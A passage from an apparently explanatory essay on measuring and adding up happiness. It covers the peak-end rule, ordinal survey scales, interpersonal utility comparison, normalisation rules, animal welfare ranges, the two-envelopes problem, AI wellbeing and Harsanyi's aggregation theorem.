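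The third condition seems to fail in everyday life. A strenuous walk is a worse way to spend the afternoon if you played tennis all morning than if you sat at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the condition applies to feelings, not activities. If the tennis has made you tired, the walk already has a lower instant utility. Their theory also implies that the order of moments makes no difference, so a miserable youth followed by a happy old age is no better than the reverse. A hedonist can accept this, since any hope or relief that comes with improvement is already counted in the instant utility of the moments when it is felt, but someone who thinks improvement matters in itself has to reject it.

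Other conditions concern measurement. *Back to Kahneman* argues that episodes that fit the theory may be hard to find, because the measure must capture every relevant aspect of how the person feels and each episode must be fully independent of the others. The scale must also stay the same throughout. Kahneman and colleagues accept that this probably fails when we compare a person's experiences as a baby with their experiences as an adult, which seriously limits any attempt to calculate the total for a whole life.

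Kahneman and colleagues are more confident about the zero point. If you put each hand in a pail of warm water at a different temperature, both hands will eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The neutral temperature varies, but they think the neutral experience is constant, and that the same is true of "neither pleasant nor unpleasant". The analogy is reasonable, but you can feel both hands at once, whereas comparing today's mood with one from ten years ago depends on memory.

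Once the theory has a zero and a ratio scale, it implies that an hour of pleasure makes up for ten hours of pain only if the pleasure is, on average, more than ten times as strong. Some philosophers deny that all pleasures and pains trade off like this. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that people who don't regret an addiction are remembering how intense the pleasure was and ignoring how briefly it lasted.

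### Remembered pain

Asking people about an experience afterwards is much easier than recording it throughout, but the two methods can give very different answers. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water was at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way but lasted another 30 seconds, during which the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. Half the participants did the short trial first. After both trials, the participants chose which one to repeat, and 69% chose the long one.

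The participants also recorded their pain throughout, on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, pain fell by at least two points in the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of these 21 chose the long trial. Only five of the other 11 did. Nobody described the extra time as pleasant, and everybody took their hand out as soon as they could. Most knew how long each trial had lasted. When the experimenters repeated the study with 37 new people who didn't have to record their pain, 65% preferred the long trial.

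Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule. People seem to judge a past experience by the average of its most intense moment and its end, and almost ignore how long it lasted. If we treat 8.5 as the worst pain, the short trial scores 8.5 and the long trial scores (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45, so people should remember the long trial as less bad. But if the pain fell steadily from 8.5 to 4.4 over the last 30 seconds, those seconds added 30 × 6.45, or about 194 point-seconds, to the total pain.

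Hospital patients did much the same. In Toronto, patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel. The examinations lasted 23 minutes on average, but varied a lot. The patients' later ratings of the procedure correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average and at only 0.03 with how long it had taken. In another study, of 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer than necessary for a randomly chosen half of the patients. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many it hurt less than what came before, and the half who had it rated the procedure better overall.

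All these experiences were short, the people in them were passive, and none combined pleasure with pain, so we can't conclude that people judge a holiday or a marriage in the same way. People also choose better when they can compare two experiences directly. If experimenters describe a long and a short trial side by side, almost everyone chooses the one with less pain. The participants in the cold-water experiment chose badly because they compared two memories.

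The cold-water result doesn't depend on doubtful assumptions about the pain scale. Apart from small differences between the two occasions, the long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus some more. Its total is therefore worse on any scale that puts pain below zero, whether or not a pain of 8.5 is about twice as bad as one of 4.4.

### Which total to maximise

A hedonist should use the summed experience. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a patient with severe amnesia who has two toasters, one of which shocks him. He never remembers the shock, so he has no preference between them and often uses the one that hurts. Neither his memories nor his choices show that anything is wrong, but on a hedonist view every shock makes his life worse.

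If a maximiser relied on people's later ratings instead, it would have a reason to add mild discomfort to the end of every painful procedure, and almost no reason to shorten a long illness. Memories still matter, because a bad memory can be unpleasant to have and can change what people do next. The second colonoscopy study tested whether a less unpleasant memory would make patients more willing to come back. If the extra minute led someone to have a later examination that found a cancer early, it could easily increase the total. But a maximiser would have to predict such effects, and couldn't read them off the patient's rating.

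Using the sum also means overruling people. Most participants in the cold-water experiment wanted to repeat the more painful trial, and a maximiser would give them the other one. Kahneman and colleagues say they are not defending paternalism. They reject the argument against it that people know what is good for them, but they think there are better arguments, such as the value of freedom. Total hedonistic utilitarianism can use this reply only where freedom makes people happier.

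### Relabelling the answers

Few people will ever record their feelings minute by minute, so most data on happiness come from surveys. Suppose researchers ask ten people in each of two towns whether they are "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy", and score the answers 0, 1 and 2. In Aford, all ten are pretty happy. In Beeford, four are very happy and six are not too happy. Aford's average is 1 and Beeford's is 0.8. But the answers are only ranked, so we could equally score them 0, 1 and 3. Beeford's average is then 1.2, which makes it the happier town. The same reversal would happen if Ann had written Aford's ten answers in her diary over ten days in March and Beeford's over ten days in April.

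Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that the problem goes deeper than the labels. In a working paper with the same title (2014), they give an example in which 28% of group B and 20% of group A are very happy, while 19% of B and 20% of A are not too happy. B has the higher average however we score the three answers. But people who give the same answer can still differ in how happy they are. If we assume happiness follows a bell-shaped curve in each group, and put the boundaries between the answers at 0 and 1, B's mean is 0.61 and A's is 0.50. Happiness also varies more in B, so its unhappiest 14% are worse off than A's. We can therefore stretch the bottom of the scale until B's mean is lower than A's, without changing anyone's place in the order.

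Bond and Lang show a general way to reverse the ranking of two groups by mean happiness. Suppose happiness in each group has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If we replace every value x with eˣ, the values keep their order and the mean becomes e^(μ + σ²/2). A group with μ = 1 and σ = 1 now has a mean of about 4.5, while a group with μ = 0.8 and σ = 1.5, which used to have the lower mean, has a mean of about 6.9. Bond and Lang prove that some transformation of this kind will always reverse the ranking unless the two groups are equally spread out.

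This would be true even if everyone reported their happiness perfectly, because Bond and Lang assume that happiness itself is only ordinal. If they are right, no scale is more correct than any other, and there is no total to maximise. If happiness comes in amounts, only one scale is right, up to the choice of unit and zero, and we can look for evidence of how far the survey numbers depart from it. *A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests asking how close the numbers are to cardinal, since they may be close without being exact.

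### How people use the numbers

One reply to Bond and Lang is that many reversals are impossible or far-fetched. *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* gives a test for the simpler kind of reversal, which changes only the scores. We split the answers into higher and lower at each possible point. If the same group has more people on the higher side at every split, no new scores can reverse the ranking. The two towns fail this test because Beeford has more people who are very happy, but Aford has more who are at least pretty happy.

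Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, revised in June 2026, go further and measure how uneven a scale has to be before a result changes. They divide the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers by its largest possible value. This ratio, C, is 0 for an evenly spaced scale and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole range. The two towns tie when we score the answers 0, 1 and 2.5. The gaps are then 0.4 and 0.6 of the range, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest possible standard deviation with three answers is 0.5, so C is 0.2, and Beeford comes out ahead only if the scale is more uneven than that.

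To find out how people use such scales, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The participants then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. Among those who passed checks on attention and understanding, the average C was about 0.17. Around 36% said they had meant the numbers to be evenly spaced, and very few had a C above 0.5. Other methods mostly gave similar or lower figures. In one, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height, which produced a C of about 0.14.

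Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mildly non-linear. That seems fair, but 0.17 is less impressive than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1, because randomly placed sliders have an average C of only about 0.3. People may also find it hard to say how they interpreted a scale, and those who use one evenly for height may not do so for happiness.

They then re-examined more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. If any rising set of scores is allowed, about 60% of the estimates can change sign, so that what seemed to make people happier seems to make them less happy. With a realistic amount of unevenness in the spacing of the scores, the figure is about 25%, and it is close to zero among the statistically significant results on which the papers based their conclusions. This is strong evidence against the view that Bond and Lang's work makes all such research worthless.

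The answer is much weaker for the sizes of effects. Kaiser and Lepinteur use data from 1.2 million Americans to calculate how much extra income would make up for being unemployed for someone at the median income of $54,000. On an evenly spaced scale, the amount is about $226,000 a year, but with a C of up to 0.2 it could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Staying unemployed and receiving an extra $250,000 a year would therefore be a good deal on the even scale and a bad one on some of the other realistic scales. A maximiser has to make trade-offs like this all the time, so knowing only that unemployment is bad and money is good is little help.

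### Do ratings predict what people do?

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether satisfaction ratings predict later behaviour, using surveys that had followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for up to 34 years. They looked at whether people dissatisfied with their home, partner, job or health were more likely to move, separate, change jobs or go to hospital the following year. In nine of twelve comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted these events better than a set of variables such as income, education and marital status. The margins were often tiny, but it is still impressive that one number did so well.

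This shows that the ratings contain information, but not that they are cardinal. Bond and Lang point out that test scores also predict how people do later in life, though each extra mark need not represent the same amount of learning. A better argument, from Kaiser and Oswald, is that the chance of leaving falls in nearly a straight line as satisfaction rises. If each extra point has about the same effect on behaviour, perhaps each represents about the same amount of satisfaction.

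The argument works only if the chance of leaving also rises in a straight line as real satisfaction falls. If people become much more likely to leave as they approach misery, and also use the bottom of the scale unevenly, the two curves could cancel out. It would be a coincidence if this happened separately for homes, jobs and health in three countries, but less of one if the same habits of mind caused it each time. Kaiser and Oswald also acknowledge that their line is slightly curved.

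None of this measures pleasure directly. Most of the studies that Kaiser and Lepinteur re-examined asked about life satisfaction, and a person can be satisfied with a life that contains little pleasure. Pain is closer to what a hedonist wants to measure, but *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* describes existing pain ratings as inaccurate and proposes a measure inspired by economists' methods for finding out how much people value things. Such methods usually rely on choices, so they risk measuring decision utility instead of how much something hurts.

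### When an order is enough

Many claims about one person's happiness don't need quantities. Suppose we rank Ann's hours on Saturday and on Sunday from worst to best. If each hour on Saturday is better than the matching one on Sunday, Saturday has the higher total on every scale. We can also say which of two months had the better median day, because changing the scores without changing the order leaves the same day in the middle. If we add a neutral point, we can say that taking away a pain and leaving everything else alone makes Ann's life better, which is all a doctor treating meaningless nerve pain needs to know.

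We need intervals to decide between Ann's concert and her evening at home. We need both intervals and a true zero to decide whether a treatment that gives her six more months, many of them with nausea, would increase her total happiness. Rough figures may be enough when the difference is large. We don't need an exact scale to know that a week of agony outweighs a slightly better breakfast. But maximising the total also means choosing between options that are close together, and the realistic scales can rank those options differently.

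## Comparing happiness between people, animals and machines

Even if we had a perfect scale for Ann's happiness and another for Ben's, we couldn't add their happiness together without knowing how a step on her scale compares with a step on his. In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that there is no scientific way to make this comparison.

### Robbins's doubt

Robbins (1932), in *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, attacked an argument that most English economists of his day accepted. According to this argument, people value an extra pound less the more money they have, so a pound means less to a rich man than to a poor one. Transferring it from the rich man to the poor one therefore increases total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that each person values extra money less as they get richer, but this compares one person's satisfaction at different incomes,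 whereas the argument needs a comparison between two people.

Robbins contrasted disagreements about what one person prefers with disagreements about how much satisfaction different people get. If we disagree about whether Ann prefers bread to beer at certain prices, we can ask her or watch what she buys. But if we disagree about whether she gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than Ben gets from £2,000, asking them won't help, because each may claim to get more. Robbins said a blood test would test their blood, not their satisfaction. He imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower caste. We could call this claim hateful, but Robbins thought we couldn't show it was false. Edgeworth had seriously made similar claims about races and classes.

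The Victorian economist Jevons had this doubt before Robbins. He saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with the amount in another (quoted in Narens and Luce, 1983). But according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, it was Robbins's position that most economists came to accept. Robbins himself thought less was at stake than his critics supposed, and in a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". He was happy for people to be treated as equally capable of satisfaction, as long as governments admitted that this was a convenient assumption and not a scientific finding.

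He points out that people have compared satisfactions differently at different times and places, and infers that the comparisons are only conventions. This inference is weak, because people have also disagreed about the distance to the sun, which is not a convention. The lack of a direct test is a more serious problem, but if we always required one, Ann couldn't know that Ben feels anything. She normally infers his pain from his injury, his behaviour and the similarity of his nervous system to hers. From the same evidence, she can infer that his broken leg hurts more than her stubbed toe. If the visitor's caste had the same physiology as everyone else and reacted to burns in the same way, we would have good reason to reject his claim. Ng (1997) similarly argues that economists were right to prefer objective concepts such as choice where these are enough, but went too far in avoiding comparisons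 of happiness where they are needed.

Everyday comparisons are too rough, though, for us to tell whether Ann enjoys a bath 10% more than Ben does, and a maximiser may need to know that.

### Why choices don't give a common unit

Choices might seem to offer something more precise. Suppose Ann prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. We offer her either a cup of tea or a gamble that gives her coffee with probability p and water otherwise. If she is indifferent between the two when p is 0.7, we can give coffee a utility of 1, water 0 and tea 0.7. But 100, 40 and 82 would work just as well, because 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. In general, if a utility function u fits her choices, so does

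u′ = au + b

for any positive number a and any number b. This change of scale is called a positive affine transformation, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example. It preserves comparisons between differences on Ann's own scale. Tea is 70% of the way from water to coffee in both versions.

Utility functions alone don't allow comparisons between two people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. If we know only their utility functions, it is meaningless to say that the difference in utility between the two drinks is twice as great for Alice as for Bob.

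This can change which outcome has the highest total. Suppose Ann gives outcome X a utility of 1 and outcome Y a utility of 0, while Ben gives X a utility of 0 and Y a utility of 0.6. X then has the higher total, 1 against 0.6. If we double Ben's numbers, Y's total rises to 1.2 and is now the higher one. Ben would still make the same choices, including between gambles, so we can't work out from his behaviour which set of numbers to use. Adding a constant to all of his numbers wouldn't change the ranking, because it would raise both totals equally, but it could if Ben existed in only one of the outcomes.

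This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to maximise the sum of people's decision utilities. The sum is undefined until someone chooses a scale for each person, and we could divide Ann's numbers by a billion without misdescribing her preferences. Real people also make inconsistent choices, so often there is no single function to rescale. The theorems about consistent choice don't solve this, because they apply to one agent's preferences and don't require that agent to add up anyone else's. An agent who wants the worst-off person to be as happy as possible can also meet their conditions.

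### Putting everyone on the same scale

The usual fix is normalisation, which rescales everyone's utilities by the same rule before adding them up. One rule gives everyone the same range by scoring each person's best outcome 1 and their worst 0. Another gives everyone the same variance, a measure of how far their utilities are spread around their average, by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

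These rules can disagree. Suppose there are four possible outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with equal ranges | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total with equal variances | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2 | 0 |

Ann and Ben already have the same range, so outcome 2 wins under the range rule. Ann's standard deviation is about 0.42 and Ben's is 0.5. Dividing each person's numbers by their standard deviation increases Ann's more than Ben's, so outcome 1 wins.

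*Statistical normalization methods* argues for equal variances on the grounds that this is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. But the rule's result can depend on options that nobody wants. If we remove outcome 4, which neither Ann nor Ben prefers to any other outcome, Ann's standard deviation becomes 0.45 and Ben's 0.47. Outcome 1 then totals 2.22 and outcome 2 totals 2.34, so outcome 2 wins. It is hard to believe that the right choice between outcomes 1 and 2 depends on whether outcome 4 is available.

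Other rules have similar problems. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes one that equalises the gap between each person's average and best outcomes, which selects outcome 2 in the four-outcome case. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that a joint search for a principled rule failed "in a certain sense". It also states a general limit on any rule that doesn't simply follow one person's wishes and never chooses an outcome when another is better for someone and worse for nobody. Such a rule can't always ignore irrelevant options, and it can't always prevent people from gaining by lying about their preferences.

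In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that if people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer, whatever they feel, then there is one correct rule for comparing them. When each person's preferences have a cardinal scale with a top and a bottom, we have to set the top to 1 and the bottom to 0. Two people at the bottom of their scales have no preferences satisfied at all, so neither can be lower than the other. The scale covers everything a person has thought of, so the result doesn't depend on which options are currently available. If all we have is each person's ranking, we can compare only the top, the bottom and an undifferentiated middle. Counting how many options are below someone's current position doesn't help, because we can divide up the options however we like.

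One strange consequence is that if Ann is good at imagining bliss, she counts as worse off than an unimaginative person with the same life, because her life falls further short of the best she can imagine. A commenter on Hausman's argument adds that if a bacterium had preferences, moving it from its worst state to its best would do as much good as doing the same for a human. Hausman takes such results as a reason to reject the theory that wellbeing is the satisfaction of preferences.

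He also considers the economist Kenneth Arrow's suggestion of asking whether you would rather be Ann in her situation or Ben in his. But you might prefer to be Ben because he is noble, not because he is better off. If you prefer to be Ann because you think she is better off, your preference depends on a comparison you have already made, so it can't be the basis for that comparison.

The same difficulty affects people who are unsure which moral theory is true. They may think that even a small chance that total utilitarianism is right should decide what they do when populations are huge, because its numbers grow with the population and those of other theories don't. Suppose that one option is a thousand people with an average happiness of 100, another is a billion people with an average of 1, and a compromise is ten million people with an average of 60. Total utilitarianism gives the largest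 population a lead of hundreds of millions of units, but the size of that lead comes from the choice of unit. If we instead set the best of the three options to 1 on each theory and an empty world to 0, the average view scores them at 1, 0.01 and 0.6, and the total view at 0.0001, 1 and 0.6. If we give both theories equal weight and add the scores, the compromise wins with 1.2.

However, Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that someone who normalises theories by equalising their variances can end up making a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory they take seriously, than the opposite choices.

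### The hedonist's reply

All of this concerns decision utility, so a hedonist can reply that it doesn't apply to pleasure. Doubling Ben's decision utilities only changes the units we use to describe his choices, but if we say that his pleasures are twice as intense as we thought, we are making a new claim about his experience, which can't be true if our earlier estimate was right. We can infer only part of what he feels from his choices, but his brain still determines the rest. Similarly, one room can be hotter than another even if we can't tell which from two unmarked thermometers.

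This is a good reply to the argument from affine transformations, but we still need evidence about feelings that doesn't come from choices alone. We can compare two thermometers by putting them in the same water and seeing where each one settles. We can't be sure that Ann and Ben ever share a feeling, though we can come close by giving both the same burn or the same dose of a painkiller. In trials of antidepressants, patients' reports of their mood correlate with measurements of their brain activity and behaviour. This supports the view that a pleasant mood has a physical basis that researchers could study, at least among humans.

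In an online debate about utilitarianism, one sceptic proposed a more demanding test. Someone would have to build a scanner that calculates happiness scores for a wide range of brains, and the scores would have to predict how happy the subjects said they were. The engineers couldn't first calibrate it on the brain in question or on others of its kind. Calibrating it to each person would show only what that person's brain does when they say "seven". To work on unfamiliar brains, the scanner would have to detect something they have in common.

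If the scanner passed, it would be strong evidence that happiness has a shared physical basis. But reports also depend on how people use words. Suppose Ben and Ann feel exactly the same pleasure, but he calls it an eight and she calls it a five. A scanner that predicts both numbers is measuring their habits of speech as well as their pleasure. To compare their feelings, we would have to separate the two, and we would need an independent idea of what makes one pleasure more intense than another. If a large brain uses ten times as many neurons as a small one to register the same reward, the scanner can count the neurons, but someone has to decide whether this means ten times as much pleasure or the same amount.

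Hedonists can sometimes manage without an exact exchange rate. If a policy gives Ann 10 units of happiness and takes 2 from Ben, it increases the total as long as each of Ben's units is worth less than five of Ann's. Human brains are similar enough that a larger difference seems unlikely, although it can happen, since some people feel no pain from injuries. When the margin is narrower or the minds are less alike, rough similarity isn't enough to show that the total increases.

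### How much a chicken can feel

The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Mind and Value*, lists many obstacles to comparing the welfare of animals and people. Researchers have few measures of what animals feel, and widely used tools for assessing their welfare may at best rank some outcomes for one kind of animal. It is often unclear even where the zero point is, below which a life isn't worth living. Some writers claim that most farmed or wild animals fall below it, but the institute points out that these claims usually rest on intuition, and that people already make biased judgements about which human lives are worth living.

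Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to quantify the comparison in a project led by the philosopher Bob Fischer. The project estimated each animal's welfare range, the difference between the best and worst states the animal can be in. Because the project assumed hedonism, this meant the difference between the animal's most intense pleasure and its most intense suffering. The researchers set the human range at 1. They searched the scientific literature for traits that might indicate a capacity for stronger feelings, such as play or anxiety-like behaviour, and used several models to convert the evidence into a range. They ran simulations to account for their uncertainty about the traits and about whether each animal was sentient at all.

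The estimates that Rethink Priorities published in 2023 included these:

| Animal | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Honey bee | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

On the median estimate, moving three chickens from their worst state to their best does about as much good as doing the same for one person. At the 5th percentile it takes 500 chickens, and at the 95th hardly more than one. The estimates for shrimp run from no feeling at all to a wider range of feeling than a human's. A farming reform that helps millions of chickens may be worth supporting on any of these chicken estimates, but the choice between helping 100 chickens and helping one person depends on which estimate is right.

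The numbers also depend on treating extra traits as evidence of stronger feelings. A person can anticipate pain, remember it and worry about what it means, so an injury may cause them several kinds of suffering, but that doesn't show that the pain itself is more intense. An animal that can't reason about danger might even need stronger pain to learn to avoid it. *Mind and Value* asks whether a bee's pleasures and pains cover only a fraction of the human range, and whether the number of neurons that process them, or the share of the brain those neurons make up, would be good evidence. Neither measure is obviously right, and they could give different results, because a bee has far fewer neurons than a person but might use most of its brain to process pain.

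Another possible measure is attention, since a pain or craving seems stronger the harder it is to think about anything else. This works well for comparing one person's feelings at different times. But if a sting takes up all of a bee's attention and a burn takes up all of Ann's, we still don't know whether the two feel equally strong. Using each animal's full attention as the unit would repeat the range rule, with the same strange result for very simple creatures.

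### The two-envelopes problem

If we average over our uncertainty, the answer can depend on whose pain we use as the unit. This is called the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another. You pick one and call the amount inside it x. The other contains either 2x or x/2, so if these seem equally likely, its expected value is 1.25x and you should swap. But you could have made the same argument if you had picked the other envelope.

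Now suppose we think that a chicken's pain from a certain injury is equally likely to be as bad as a human's or only a tenth as bad. We can spare either three chickens or one human from it. If we use the human's pain as the unit, a chicken's pain has an expected value of

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

so three chickens count for 1.65 and we should help them. If we use the chicken's pain as the unit, the human's pain is worth either 1 or 10, and its expected value is

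0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5

which is more than 3, so we should help the human. The probabilities and the possible ratios are the same in both calculations.

The calculations differ in whose pain they hold fixed. The human unit is correct if human pain has the same intensity in both cases and only chicken pain is uncertain, while the chicken unit is correct if chicken pain is the same in both cases. We can't see this difference from a single average ratio, because the ratio doesn't include the total amount of pain in each case.

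Hedonists have a reason to hold human pain fixed: we know from experience what it is like, and discoveries about chickens won't change how our own injuries felt. But a chicken that could reason as well as we do and had the same evidence about the ratio would hold its own pain fixed, conclude that the human was worth 5.5 chickens, and want to help the human. If the comparison is a fact about feelings, at least one of us is using the wrong unit, even though we would each be relying on the feeling we know best.

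The problem gets worse when we are unsure what makes a pain matter as well as how intense it is. Suppose that on one theory pain matters in proportion to the number of neurons involved, while on another, pains of equal felt intensity matter equally. A human's pain may matter more on one theory than on the other, so we can't hold its value fixed to compare them. We would then have to choose a common unit for the two theories, which is the problem that normalisation was meant to solve.

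### Pleasure in language agents

Chickens at least have nerves and opioid systems related to ours. We can't use shared biology to infer that a machine is happy, and a machine that says it is happy may only be repeating what people say. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini therefore start from theories of what mental states are and ask which of these theories existing AI systems satisfy.

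Their main example is the language agent, a program that combines a language model with stored memories and goals. In a 2023 experiment, researchers placed several of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each had a description of its job, relationships and aims, and recorded its observations in ordinary sentences. The program prompted the language model to rate the importance of these memories, draw general conclusions from them and plan each day. One agent, whose description included the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting residents and asking what activities they would like.

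Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most leading theories imply that this agent has beliefs and desires. It acts in ways that tend to bring about the party, its behaviour is hard to explain without that aim, and the written sentence stating the aim helps cause its actions. If desires are tendencies to act or stored representations with the right effects, the agent seems to have them. Some philosophers think a desire must also involve a tendency to feel something, in which case the agent may have none.

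Pleasure is harder to establish. If it is a distinctive feeling or tone, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see little reason to think that language agents have it. If it is an attitude, the agents may come closer to having it. They discuss one theory, from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, that pleasure represents an increase in how well one's desires are satisfied overall. They suggest that an engineer could meet this condition with a small change to the program. After each action, the program would prompt the language model to estimate how far the action had advanced the agent's goals.

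If the answer counts as pleasure, an engineer could apparently create more pleasure by changing the question so that the answer is always "great success". Schroeder's theory may have a way to resist this, since a pleasure that misrepresents how things are going could count as an error. But it would still be a pleasure, so a hedonist would have to include it. The amount would also be as arbitrary as the size of the rewards in Daswani and Leike's framework, since the scale for success could run to 10 or to 100. Many readers will conclude that the added step produces a record of success but no pleasure.

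Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it easier to defend other forms of wellbeing. If getting what you want makes your life go better, a successful party may benefit the agent that planned it. They consider the objection that a tendency to act doesn't count without genuine attraction, and suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to an action when it chooses it by reasoning from its basic goals, rather than acting from something like a compulsion. Theories that value knowledge and achievement could also apply to agents such as Voyager, which plays the computer game *Minecraft*, builds up a library of skills and uses them to make increasingly complicated objects. None of this would increase the total that a hedonist wants to maximise unless the agent also felt pleasure.

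Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also deny that an agent must be conscious to have wellbeing. Suppose a being behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. If its achievements don't make its life go better, they argue, giving it a permanent experience of a plain white visual field wouldn't change that. Nor would a permanent feeling of mild pleasure, because "sprinkling pleasure on top" of a human's behaviour doesn't explain why the achievements should start to count. This is close to the fairy dust image, but they use it to argue about achievements and desires. A hedonist can agree that the pleasure adds no value to the achievements and still say it is good for the being because it feels good.

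A conscious machine would raise a further difficulty about time. *Mind and Value* asks whether the length of an experience should be measured by the clock or as the subject experiences it. Suppose engineers run the same artificial mind at double speed, so that it gets through a pleasant day in twelve hours. By the clock it has had half as much pleasure, but from its own point of view nothing has changed. The formula for total happiness adds up pleasure over time, so the total depends on which kind of time we use.

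### Measuring what models choose

Researchers have started to measure the preferences of language models directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) showed models many pairs of outcomes, asked which one they preferred, and fitted a utility to each outcome. These utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. The results can show how a model trades one good off against another, which helps predict what it will do. But these are decision utilities, so they don't show whether the model feels any pleasure.

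Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing valence in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* They asked models to win as many points as possible in a simple game, but told them the highest-scoring option would cause them pain of a stated intensity. Some models chose the points when the stated pain was mild but gave them up when it was severe. Biologists look for similar trade-offs in animals, because an animal that accepts a shock for a large reward but not for a small one seems to be weighing the two rather than just reacting by reflex.

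The evidence is much weaker for a language model. A hermit crab gets an actual shock, whereas the models only read a sentence about pain. They had learned from vast amounts of human writing in which people avoid severe pain and put up with mild pain, so they could produce the same pattern by imitation. A better test would look for an internal state that makes a model seek or avoid things even when its training text gives it no example to copy. Researchers would also need a reason to think that this state feels good or bad. *Mind and Value* notes that there are relatively few well-developed theories of pleasant and unpleasant experience, and that it is unclear whether any will yield criteria as specific as those for consciousness. Without such criteria, an engineer who could read every number inside a machine would still not know which, if any, measured its pleasure.

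## Adding happiness across many minds

Even if researchers found a common scale, so that 3 units of happiness for Ann were the same amount as 3 units for Ben, an outcome in which each has 3 might not be worth exactly 6. Besides the total, we might care about equality, or give extra weight to whoever is worst off. Bentham told lawmakers to add up everyone's balance of pleasure, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that he never tried to justify the adding.

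### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi offered a justification in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem is about a fixed group of people and the lotteries they might face, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In Greaves's version, it has three premises:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries from worse to better for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so we can rank lotteries by their average utility for that person, weighted by probability.
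2. The ranking of lotteries from worse to better overall obeys the same axioms.
3. If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall. This is a version of the Pareto principle.

The conclusion is that the overall value of an outcome x is a weighted sum of its utilities for the n people in the group:

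U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + c

Here uᵢ(x) is the utility of x for person i, aᵢ is a positive weight and c is a constant. None of the premises involves adding people's utilities, so it is surprising that they imply a sum.

For example, suppose Ann and Ben can each get a holiday, which has utility 1 for them, or stay at home, which has utility 0. Let the overall value be 0 if neither goes, a if only Ann goes and b if only Ben goes. Now compare two lotteries decided by a fair coin. In the first, both go on heads and neither goes on tails. In the second, Ann goes on heads and Ben goes on tails. Each person has a half chance of a holiday in both lotteries, so the lotteries are equally good for each of them and, by the third premise, equally good overall. By the second premise, the value of each lottery is the average of the values of its two outcomes. Half the value of both going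 must therefore equal half of a plus half of b, so the value of both going is a + b. The same argument works for utilities of any size, as long as the outcomes it compares are possible. *Measure of Morality* (2025) guarantees that they are by assuming that every combination of utilities occurs in some possible state of society.

The example also gives anyone who thinks equality matters in itself a principled reason to reject the third premise. The first way of using the coin always leaves Ann and Ben equal, while the second always leaves one of them at home, so such a person will prefer the first. The second premise is also open to doubt. If there is only one holiday and Ann and Ben have equal weight, the premise implies that giving it to Ann outright is exactly as good as tossing a coin for it, though the coin seems fairer. A hedonist can accept both results, because any resentment at unfair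 treatment already counts as displeasure.

Loosening the third premise a little doesn't help the egalitarian much. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the overall ranking departs only slightly from the Pareto principle, overall value is still close to a weighted sum.

### Whether the numbers measure happiness

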